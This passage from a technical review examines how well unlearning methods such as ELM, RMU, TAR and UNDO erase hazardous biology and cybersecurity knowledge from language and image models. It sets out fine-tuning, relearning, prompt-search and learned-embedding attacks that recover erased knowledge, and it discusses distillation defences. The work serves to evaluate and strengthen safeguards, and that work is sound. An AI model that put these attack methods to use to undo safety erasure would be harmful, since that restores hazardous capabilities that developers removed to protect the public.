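ELM had the lowest score after erasure and the highest after tampering, when its score matched the original model's. Prompt attacks also raised ELM's score more than any other method's. The best prompt attack raised the original model's score by five points, so some of ELM's 14-point rise may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge.

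Little of the recovered accuracy can come from attacks that simply force the model to output the right answer letter. An attacker who knows the answer to a question can often find a prompt that makes the model output it, whether or not the model contains any knowledge of the subject. To prevent this, Che and colleagues required each attack to use the same change on every question, and they tuned the attacks on questions left out of the test.

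Their results table does not list which attack brought ELM to 71%, but it was very probably fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had preserved general ability, and no other kind of attack was as effective overall. It also took little training. The abstract gives the budget as 16 training steps, although the appendix lists some runs of 50 steps on 400 passages.

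With six of the eight methods, a single training step on a small batch of harmless biology papers raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions by more than 25 points. One step on harmless text can't have taught the model that many answers, so it must still have known most of them. This suggests that linear probes can miss such knowledge in larger models too, as they did in Kaleem's small models.

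### Why one study found 42% and the other 71%

The two studies attacked different models and erased knowledge from them differently. Gandikota and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 5,000 short passages, using rank-4 adapters in four early layers. Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,600 longer passages, roughly the same amount of text, using rank-64 adapters. They also chose their own settings for ELM, but this doesn't appear to have made the erasure less thorough. Before the attacks, their model scored 24% on the biology questions, while the ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the original paper scored 32%.

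The strength of the attack is a more likely explanation. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks with different data and settings and reported the best result, while Gandikota and colleagues reported only one. Picking the best of nine scores raises the result a little by luck, but luck can't explain a 29-point gap on a biology test with more than 1,200 questions. Che and colleagues also found that the success of fine-tuning attacks varied widely across set-ups, so a single run could easily miss knowledge that another would recover.

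Running the stronger attacks on the Zephyr-7B model that Gandikota and colleagues released would settle the question. Until someone runs them, 71% is the better guide to how much knowledge ELM leaves in the model, because a failed or partly successful attack sets only a lower limit on what remains.

### What resistance to tampering cost

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) was the only method in the comparison that resisted fine-tuning. At each training step, TAR simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the model's weights to make that attack less effective. The best attack raised the model's score only to 36%, but the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues consider TAR's robustness unremarkable.

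Poor general ability may not fully explain TAR's result, though. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, damaged the model about as badly. The two models had almost the same MT-Bench score and scored 52% and 54% on MMLU. Yet tampering brought the gradient-difference model back to 67%. Training against simulated attacks therefore seems to have made the knowledge harder to recover, even though the model was of little use.

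Tampering tests also help evaluate models whose weights stay private. In 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much erased knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the co-authors had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what some future prompt might reveal. For ELM, known prompts reached 38%, while the estimate from fine-tuning is 71%.

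### Separating recovered knowledge from new knowledge

Training a model on hazardous papers may give it new knowledge as well as restore what was erased. This is a particular concern with WMDP because its biology questions come from the papers in the forget set. Some of the rise to 42.2% in Zephyr-7B could therefore be new learning.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in 2024 that addresses this problem. They split the facts to be erased into two groups, T (80%) and V (20%), chosen so that T reveals as little as possible about V. The developer erases both groups. The attacker then trains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Since the attacker never supplied the facts in V, any that return must have remained in the model after erasure.

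Dates of historical events suit this test well, because knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help much in guessing the date of another. Facts in hazardous biology are more closely related. Someone who learns 80% of the subject can often rule out a wrong answer in the remaining 20%, so a small rise on V doesn't prove that the model retained those facts, though a large rise is much stronger evidence that it did.

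In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B after erasure with RMU. Erasure reduced accuracy on V from 64.0% to 26.7%, and training on T raised it to 49.8%, recovering 62% of the loss. For the dates of twentieth-century events, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 33.0% and then rose to 64.3%, recovering 88% of the loss. These facts had little to do with one another, so that recovery is unlikely to be new learning.

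Neither study of ELM divided the facts in this way. Che and colleagues' runs on harmless papers serve much the same purpose, since those papers also leave out the answers, but dividing the facts would show how much of ELM's rise to 71% came from retained knowledge.

### Low recovery in a broken model

A low recovery score can also be misleading. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave 11 erased versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same brief training on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows accuracy before and after that training for four of them. Align-then-Unlearn works on the model's predictions of meaning instead of its tokens.

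| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | 77.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 60.0% → 77.5% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9% → 69.4% | 72.5% → 77.5% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Align-then-Unlearn | 69.8% → 70.5% | 75.0% → 80.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

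Little hazardous knowledge returned after the attacks on gradient ascent and Align-then-Unlearn, but this doesn't show that either method is resistant. Align-then-Unlearn had erased nothing, so there was nothing to recover, and gradient ascent had reduced the model to guessing on every subject. A recovery score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores before the attack, both on the target and on other subjects.

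RMU's results also show that relearning can repair damage to harmless knowledge. Training on documents about hazardous biology also returned accuracy on harmless biology to its original level. The harmless set is small, so the exact figures are rough, but RMU's score on harmless computer-security questions rose in the same way, from 50% to 75%. RMU seems to have disrupted the model's handling of whole subjects, and a little training reversed this for both harmless and hazardous questions.

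In Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had also reduced general knowledge to chance. This time the same attack raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 17 points. The training may have repaired a broken model more than it uncovered facts the erasure had targeted. As with gradient difference in the earlier comparison, severe damage does not guarantee that knowledge is gone.

Ataee and Triantafillou propose a way to spot such damage without running an attack. For each weight θᵢ, they average the squared gradient of the text-prediction loss L over a set of texts:

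Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

The change caused by erasure can be measured as ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖, where F and F′ list how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts are to each weight, before and after erasure. On hazardous text, the change was 7.1% for RMU and 4.2% for gradient ascent. On Wikipedia text, it was 0.2% for RMU but 15.3% for gradient ascent, which suggests that gradient ascent had changed the model far beyond the target.

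Across the 11 models, larger changes on hazardous text tended to go with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65), partly because a model has to forget something before it can regain it. A large change was therefore not evidence of durable erasure. The 12 methods in the wider study include neither ELM nor any method with a prompted teacher.

### Erasing in directions that training rarely restores

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why relearning is so easy and a way to make it harder. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Erasure mainly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

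Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps as approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose cT = 3. A direction with a variance of 1 regains 95% of what it lost, while one with a variance of 0.01 regains only 3%. The dominant directions recover quickly because many different texts use them, so training on almost any related passage pushes them back.

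The remedy is to remove the dominant directions before computing the erasing loss. If h is an activation vector and v₁, …, v_K are the directions to remove, each of length 1, the loss uses

h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ

in place of h. The average activation counts as one of the removed directions. Training then has to change the model along the remaining directions.

Xiao and colleagues added this step to MLP Breaking, a method that trains the outputs of a model's MLPs to point away from their original directions. They also combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives the results of Deeb and Roger's test on hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

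| Training | After erasure | After relearning | Gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 28.9 | 58.7% |
| With minor directions | 29.1% | 57.5% | 28.5 | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 7.6 | 64.8% |
| With both | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 | 64.5% |

The gap of 3.6 points is impressive, especially as the MMLU score hardly fell, but CIR accounts for most of the narrowing. The new step, involving the minor directions, narrowed the gap by less than half a point on its own.

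The gap between accuracy before and after relearning can also make a method look better because it erased less in the first place. On cybersecurity, adding the minor directions to CIR narrowed the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Only about half of that came from lower accuracy after relearning, which fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, and the rest came from accuracy before relearning rising from 20.2% to 25.9%. The result also depends on how many directions are removed. On the biology questions, removing only two left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, worse than CIR alone.

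These experiments did not include ELM or a prompted teacher either. ELM's loss applies to the model's output probabilities, so the remedy would have to be adapted somewhat. If ELM also mainly changes the dominant directions, that would help explain why a short attack could return an ELM-trained model to the original model's score. Measuring the ELM-trained model's activations before and after relearning would test this.

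### How the text tests match the image tests

The table pairs the tests on image models with their closest equivalents for text. The last column shows whether Gandikota and colleagues or Che and colleagues ran the text version on ELM.

| Test on image models | Closest test on language models | Run on ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prompt text | Search for prompt text | Yes |
| Learned embedding | Learned embedding | Yes |
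| Direction added to the activations | Learned change to the activations | Yes |
| Noise added during generation | Repeated random sampling | No |
| Finishing an image that the original model began | Continuing an answer that the original model began | No |
| Further training | Relearning | Yes |

Prompt searches have also worked on models trained with UNDIAL or trained to say "I don't know". In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 100 hazardous-biology questions and raised the share on which they obtained the right answer from 26–32% to 69–93%. However, their search had access to the answers and may have forced the models to give some of them.

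The clearest published figures for learned embeddings come from the Harry Potter model. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) froze the model's weights and adjusted an extra input vector until the model began its replies with a cooperative phrase that did not contain the answer. On 55 questions about the books, the original Llama-2 answered 34.5% correctly, the erased model 3.6%, and the erased model with the learned vector 30.9%. A vector trained on a quarter of the questions had a success rate of 28.6% on the others.

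This is better evidence than the image version in one respect. Pham and colleagues learned their new word from pictures of the erased concept, but the vector for the Harry Potter model was derived without using the answers, so the answers must have come from the model.

The 30.9% figure still overstates how complete the recovery was. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any of several attempts gave the right answer, including answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers. With only the final layer, the figure was 25.5%. The original model scored 34.5% with one attempt per question and would presumably have scored higher with more.

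Repeated sampling alone was nearly as effective. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 random replies to each question without any learned vector, the right answer appeared at least once for 27.8% of questions. This resembles the added-noise test on image models, where Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 attempts. Neither team that attacked ELM reported such a test, which is easy to run and needs no access to the weights. On multiple-choice questions, it would need a correction for guessing, since 100 random guesses among four options will almost always include the right one.

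Che and colleagues tried learned embeddings on ELM but found fine-tuning more effective across the methods. The evidence on images and text also agrees most closely on fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated subjects can weaken an erasure in an image model, and fine-tuning on harmless biology papers had a similar effect on most of the erased language models, so someone could undo an erasure in either kind of model by accident.

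The most important missing test for ELM is whether the erased model can continue what the original model began. In text, this would mean giving the erased model the first part of a correct explanation and measuring whether it continues correctly. Lynch and colleagues tried something similar when they gave the Harry Potter model the opening lines of the first book, which made it modestly more familiar with the series.

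The result for ELM is hard to predict because the student was trained on passages full of half-written terms, but the contrast between expert and novice is probably weakest once a term has begun.

Such a test would need a control, because the opening of an explanation reveals part of the rest. A model that had never studied viruses could complete some sentences about them from grammar and general knowledge. The models that *Deep Ignorance* trained on filtered data would serve as the control, and continuations would count as recovered knowledge only if ELM got them right more often than those models did.

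## Copying the erased model's behaviour into new weights

A short fine-tuning attack brought an ELM-erased model back to the original's score on hazardous biology. One possible reason is that ELM's training target poorly imitates a model that never learned the subject, since a simulated novice's answers still reflect a good deal of knowledge. Another is that the model being trained starts as a copy of the original, so the knowledge is already in its weights. DUET, SHRED and the other self-conditioned methods share both features, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

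In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues separated them by training small models from scratch, including some that had never seen the unwanted material.

### A perfect target with the old weights

In the language experiment, the original model had about 100 million parameters and was trained on English and Korean text. The aim was to remove Korean and keep English. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model had about 300 million parameters and was trained on English text and all four arithmetic operations. The aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each task, Lee and colleagues also trained a "filtered" model on data without the unwanted material.

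They then used the filtered model as a teacher, whose behaviour is the target that erasure methods try to approximate. One student started from the original model's weights and another from random weights. Both trained on wanted and unwanted material until their predictions almost matched the teacher's.

Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training the models on the unwanted subject for up to 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. The student with the original's weights regained the ability quickly. The random student and the filtered model learned it slowly, at about the same rate.

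The difference in speed matters more than the final score, because the attack was strong enough to teach the subject from scratch. Lee and colleagues mention in an online discussion that even the filtered arithmetic model reached 50%.

A student can therefore match a teacher that truly lacks the knowledge and still relearn it quickly if the student's initial weights come from a model that had it, so a flawed target is not needed to explain recovery. For ELM, this suggests that a more convincing imitation of a novice would not be enough to prevent relearning.

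### Suppressing first, then starting afresh

A developer who already had a filtered model would not need to erase anything. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary erasure to the original model, used it as the teacher in place of the filtered one, and trained a randomly initialised student on its predictions.

They tried suppressing the original with gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given unwanted text. The table gives the average loss for predicting the next token, where higher means worse. The RMU row shows results for its gentlest setting.

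| Suppression | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 |

Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the models' vocabulary would produce a loss of about 12.5, so MaxEnt left the model almost guessing at random in Korean. Gradient difference made it far worse than guessing. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. RMU got multiplication and division below 5% only at settings that also cut addition and subtraction to 52% or less.

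The fresh student then trained on the full original mixture, for as many steps as the original model. The mixture included Korean text, but the teacher's predictions on that text gave the student almost nothing to learn from. Nobody had to sort the whole mixture, because suppression needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data.

With all three methods and on both tasks, the fresh student resisted relearning better than its suppressed teacher did. In some cases it came close to the filtered model. The clearest weak case was RMU on arithmetic, where poor suppression left a student that relearned quickly. Taken together, the experiments give this picture:

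| Teacher | Student starts from the original's weights | Student starts from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on filtered data | Relearns fast | Relearns slowly |
| Suppressed original | Relearns fast (the suppressed model itself) | Usually relearns more slowly, but fast if suppression was weak |

The starting weights explain most of the contrast, though the training target also matters. A freshly initialised student has no hidden knowledge of the erased content, but it can learn any that remains in its teacher's outputs.

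### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues' cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages a copy of the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random value of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. The damaged copy then learns from the suppressed model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

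Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and a random value of −0.03 changes that by only 0.06 × −0.03, giving about 0.018. Changing β made little difference in most of the language tests, whereas raising α consistently slowed relearning.

To measure robustness, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale from the suppressed model, at 0, to the filtered model, at 1:

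robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Here P is performance on the unwanted subject after relearning. If P were 80% for the suppressed model, 50% for the filtered model and 65% for the UNDO model, robustness would be 0.5.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain.

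UNDO also resisted relearning better than the competing methods after both 40 and 500 steps. UNDIAL, the competing method closest to a self-conditioned one, does not damage the starting weights. Its weaker result is consistent with the explanation based on starting weights but does not isolate their effect, because UNDIAL and MaxEnt also use different targets.

A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post objected that reaching even half of the filtered model's robustness took around 30% of the computation for retraining. The researchers replied that the exact percentage may not apply to other developers. They were surprised that full distillation had taken about as long as pretraining, and suspected that they had trained the original models too briefly or chosen a poor distillation setting.

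UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge were less encouraging. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using α = 0.25 and no random noise, so they damaged the model only by multiplying every weight by 0.75. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity. But the model's MMLU score recovered only to 49%, compared with 55% for the original, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. With more damage, the score recovered less, reaching just 37% at α = 0.35 and staying at chance at α = 0.6.

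Lee and colleagues blame this result on too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's original training, whereas repair at α = 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. A company with the original data and more computing power might do better, but nobody has yet shown this.

### What the teacher's other predictions give away

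Korean and English are easy to tell apart, which makes them a favourable test. Lee and colleagues had less success with a small model trained on children's stories. They suppressed its ability to tell stories involving trees and trained a fresh student on its predictions, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Trees appear in the same contexts as birds, gardens and parks, so the teacher's predictions about those may have taught the student much of what it needed to relearn stories about trees.

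Dropping the unwanted text from the distillation data does not always solve this. It worked for Korean, but when the researchers tried it in a setting where wanted and unwanted text had similar contexts, the student still did well on the unwanted material. They give the example of a company with two data centres, one of them secret. A harmless sentence begins "The company's data center is in" and ends with the public location. A teacher trained on both locations also gives a high probability to the secret one, so the student learns the secret location even though the sentence never mentions it.

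Hazardous virology is more like the trees than Korean, because it is closely related to ordinary biology. An ELM-erased teacher might change the subject when a passage looks dangerous but predict normally in a paper on vaccines, and those predictions could pass related facts to the student.

ELM pushes the probability of the correct answer below an untaught model's estimate, which could also leak the erased knowledge. A fresh student that learns to avoid "Ron" in particular after "Harry turned to" has learned a negative association between the two names. MaxEnt avoids this problem because its ideal target gives every token the same probability. The leak may be small in practice, since the distillation loss barely distinguishes between two very unlikely tokens, but checking this would require a relearning test.

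A teacher model can pass on preferences as well as facts. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on number sequences generated by a model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. In their experiments this happened only when teacher and student shared the same base model. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by one of Lee's team, gives this as a further reason to start the student from random weights. By the same reasoning, UNDO's damaged copy is riskier because it keeps part of its teacher's weights.

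Later results complicate the argument. A summary of the expanded version in *Nature*, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, reports transfer between models with different starting weights in an experiment on handwritten digits. But in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in open models when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained with its default system prompt mentioned "wolf" in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

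The students in the subliminal learning experiments were trained on sampled numbers, while a distilled student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry far more information. The experiments also tested the transfer of a preference for owls rather than a body of knowledge. Subliminal learning is therefore more a reason to test the copied model than evidence that copying fails.

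### Whether lasting erasure needs new weights

*Bitter Lessons* draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does. The essay argues that no edit that takes little compute is likely to remove an ability permanently, because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. Permanent removal requires enough damage to the weights, though such damage doesn't guarantee it.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a contrary result. It tracked 50 erasure runs and attacked each with the same fine-tuning. Reductions in accuracy made before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% generally persisted, while later ones were usually reversible. On this account, erasure is fragile because it disturbs the rest of the model.

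The two views may be compatible. Relearning can repair a disrupted model, as it did with RMU. UNDO heavily disrupts the model but repairs it before release, using a teacher whose outputs leave out the knowledge. Still, the results from CIR and from Xiao and colleagues, who built on it, are evidence against treating new weights as the only route.

How far the weights move is also a poor guide to how well the erasure resists relearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a method that changed the weights more also resisted relearning better, but random damage moves weights a long way without targeting anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) instead scored whether a change fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 erased models, this score had a rank correlation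 of −0.78 with the amount of memorised text that relearning brought back, compared with −0.36 for distance.

Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates its input. If a weight's input is active mainly on forgotten text, an attacker who trains on other text will barely change it, so an edit to it should last. This argument is weaker when the attacker has the forgotten text.

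Chen and colleagues used the principle to set selected weights to zero, without distillation. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with TOFU's invented authors, against an attacker who trained on both forgotten and retained text. Extraction strength measures how much of the memorised text the model can reproduce.

| Model | Extraction strength before relearning | After relearning | Utility after relearning |
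|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.66 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.66 |
| Selected weights set to zero | 0.093 | 0.195 | 0.60 |

Zeroing weights resisted recovery best among the erasure methods here, but it reduced utility somewhat and did not match the never-trained model. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a stronger version of zeroing kept cybersecurity accuracy at 42% after training on retained text, compared with 55% for RMU. The original model had scored 58%, so the zeroing had left much of the knowledge intact. It had also lowered MMLU from 79% to 67%.

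### Larger models, ELM's target and image generators

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an extension of Lee and colleagues' method to language models larger than Gemma-2-2B. Nor does anyone seem to have trained a fresh or heavily damaged student on an ELM-style target, or on the outputs of an erased diffusion model. One obstacle for image models is the high cost of retraining, which Li and colleagues give in *Erased but Recoverable* as the reason most image methods edit an existing model instead.

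The image experiment closest to UNDO found no added resistance to relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) mixed small amounts of random noise into Stable Diffusion's weights while erasing nudity with Erased Stable Diffusion. The nudity score fell from 0.41 to 0.22. But the paper's measure of resistance, which adds up the model's excess loss during relearning, also fell slightly, from 538 to 524, so the model relearned a little faster. The experiment did not test UNDO itself, because it added the noise during erasure and did not afterwards rebuild the model from a suppressed teacher's outputs.

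*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025), which edits the original weights, compared erased image generators with models retrained on only the retained images. The erased model relearned a handwritten digit more slowly than the retrained one, but relearned a category of faces faster. Success with simple images therefore did not guarantee success with more complex ones, which is also a reason to be cautious about results from 100-million-parameter language models.

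Distillation is already common for image generators because it makes them faster. Ziv and Sharif studied erasure after that step. If developers erased a concept before distilling, the student would usually still inherit it, because students usually start from their teacher's weights.

Even starting the student from random weights might not help if the teacher's erasure depends mainly on the prompt naming the concept, as in ESD-x. Suppose the distillation data include a photograph of a church captioned "a quiet village". The teacher would probably still predict the noise in a way that completes the church, and the student would learn to draw one. An image version of this method would therefore need either a teacher that has lost the concept under every caption or training images that don't contain it.

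The missing experiment for ELM is simpler. Researchers could use the expert and novice prefixes to erase one subject from a small model, then train a randomly initialised student to copy the erased model. They could then retrain both on the erased subject, alongside a model whose original training data excluded it. The subject should share vocabulary with the retained text, because separating two languages is much easier than separating two branches of biology.
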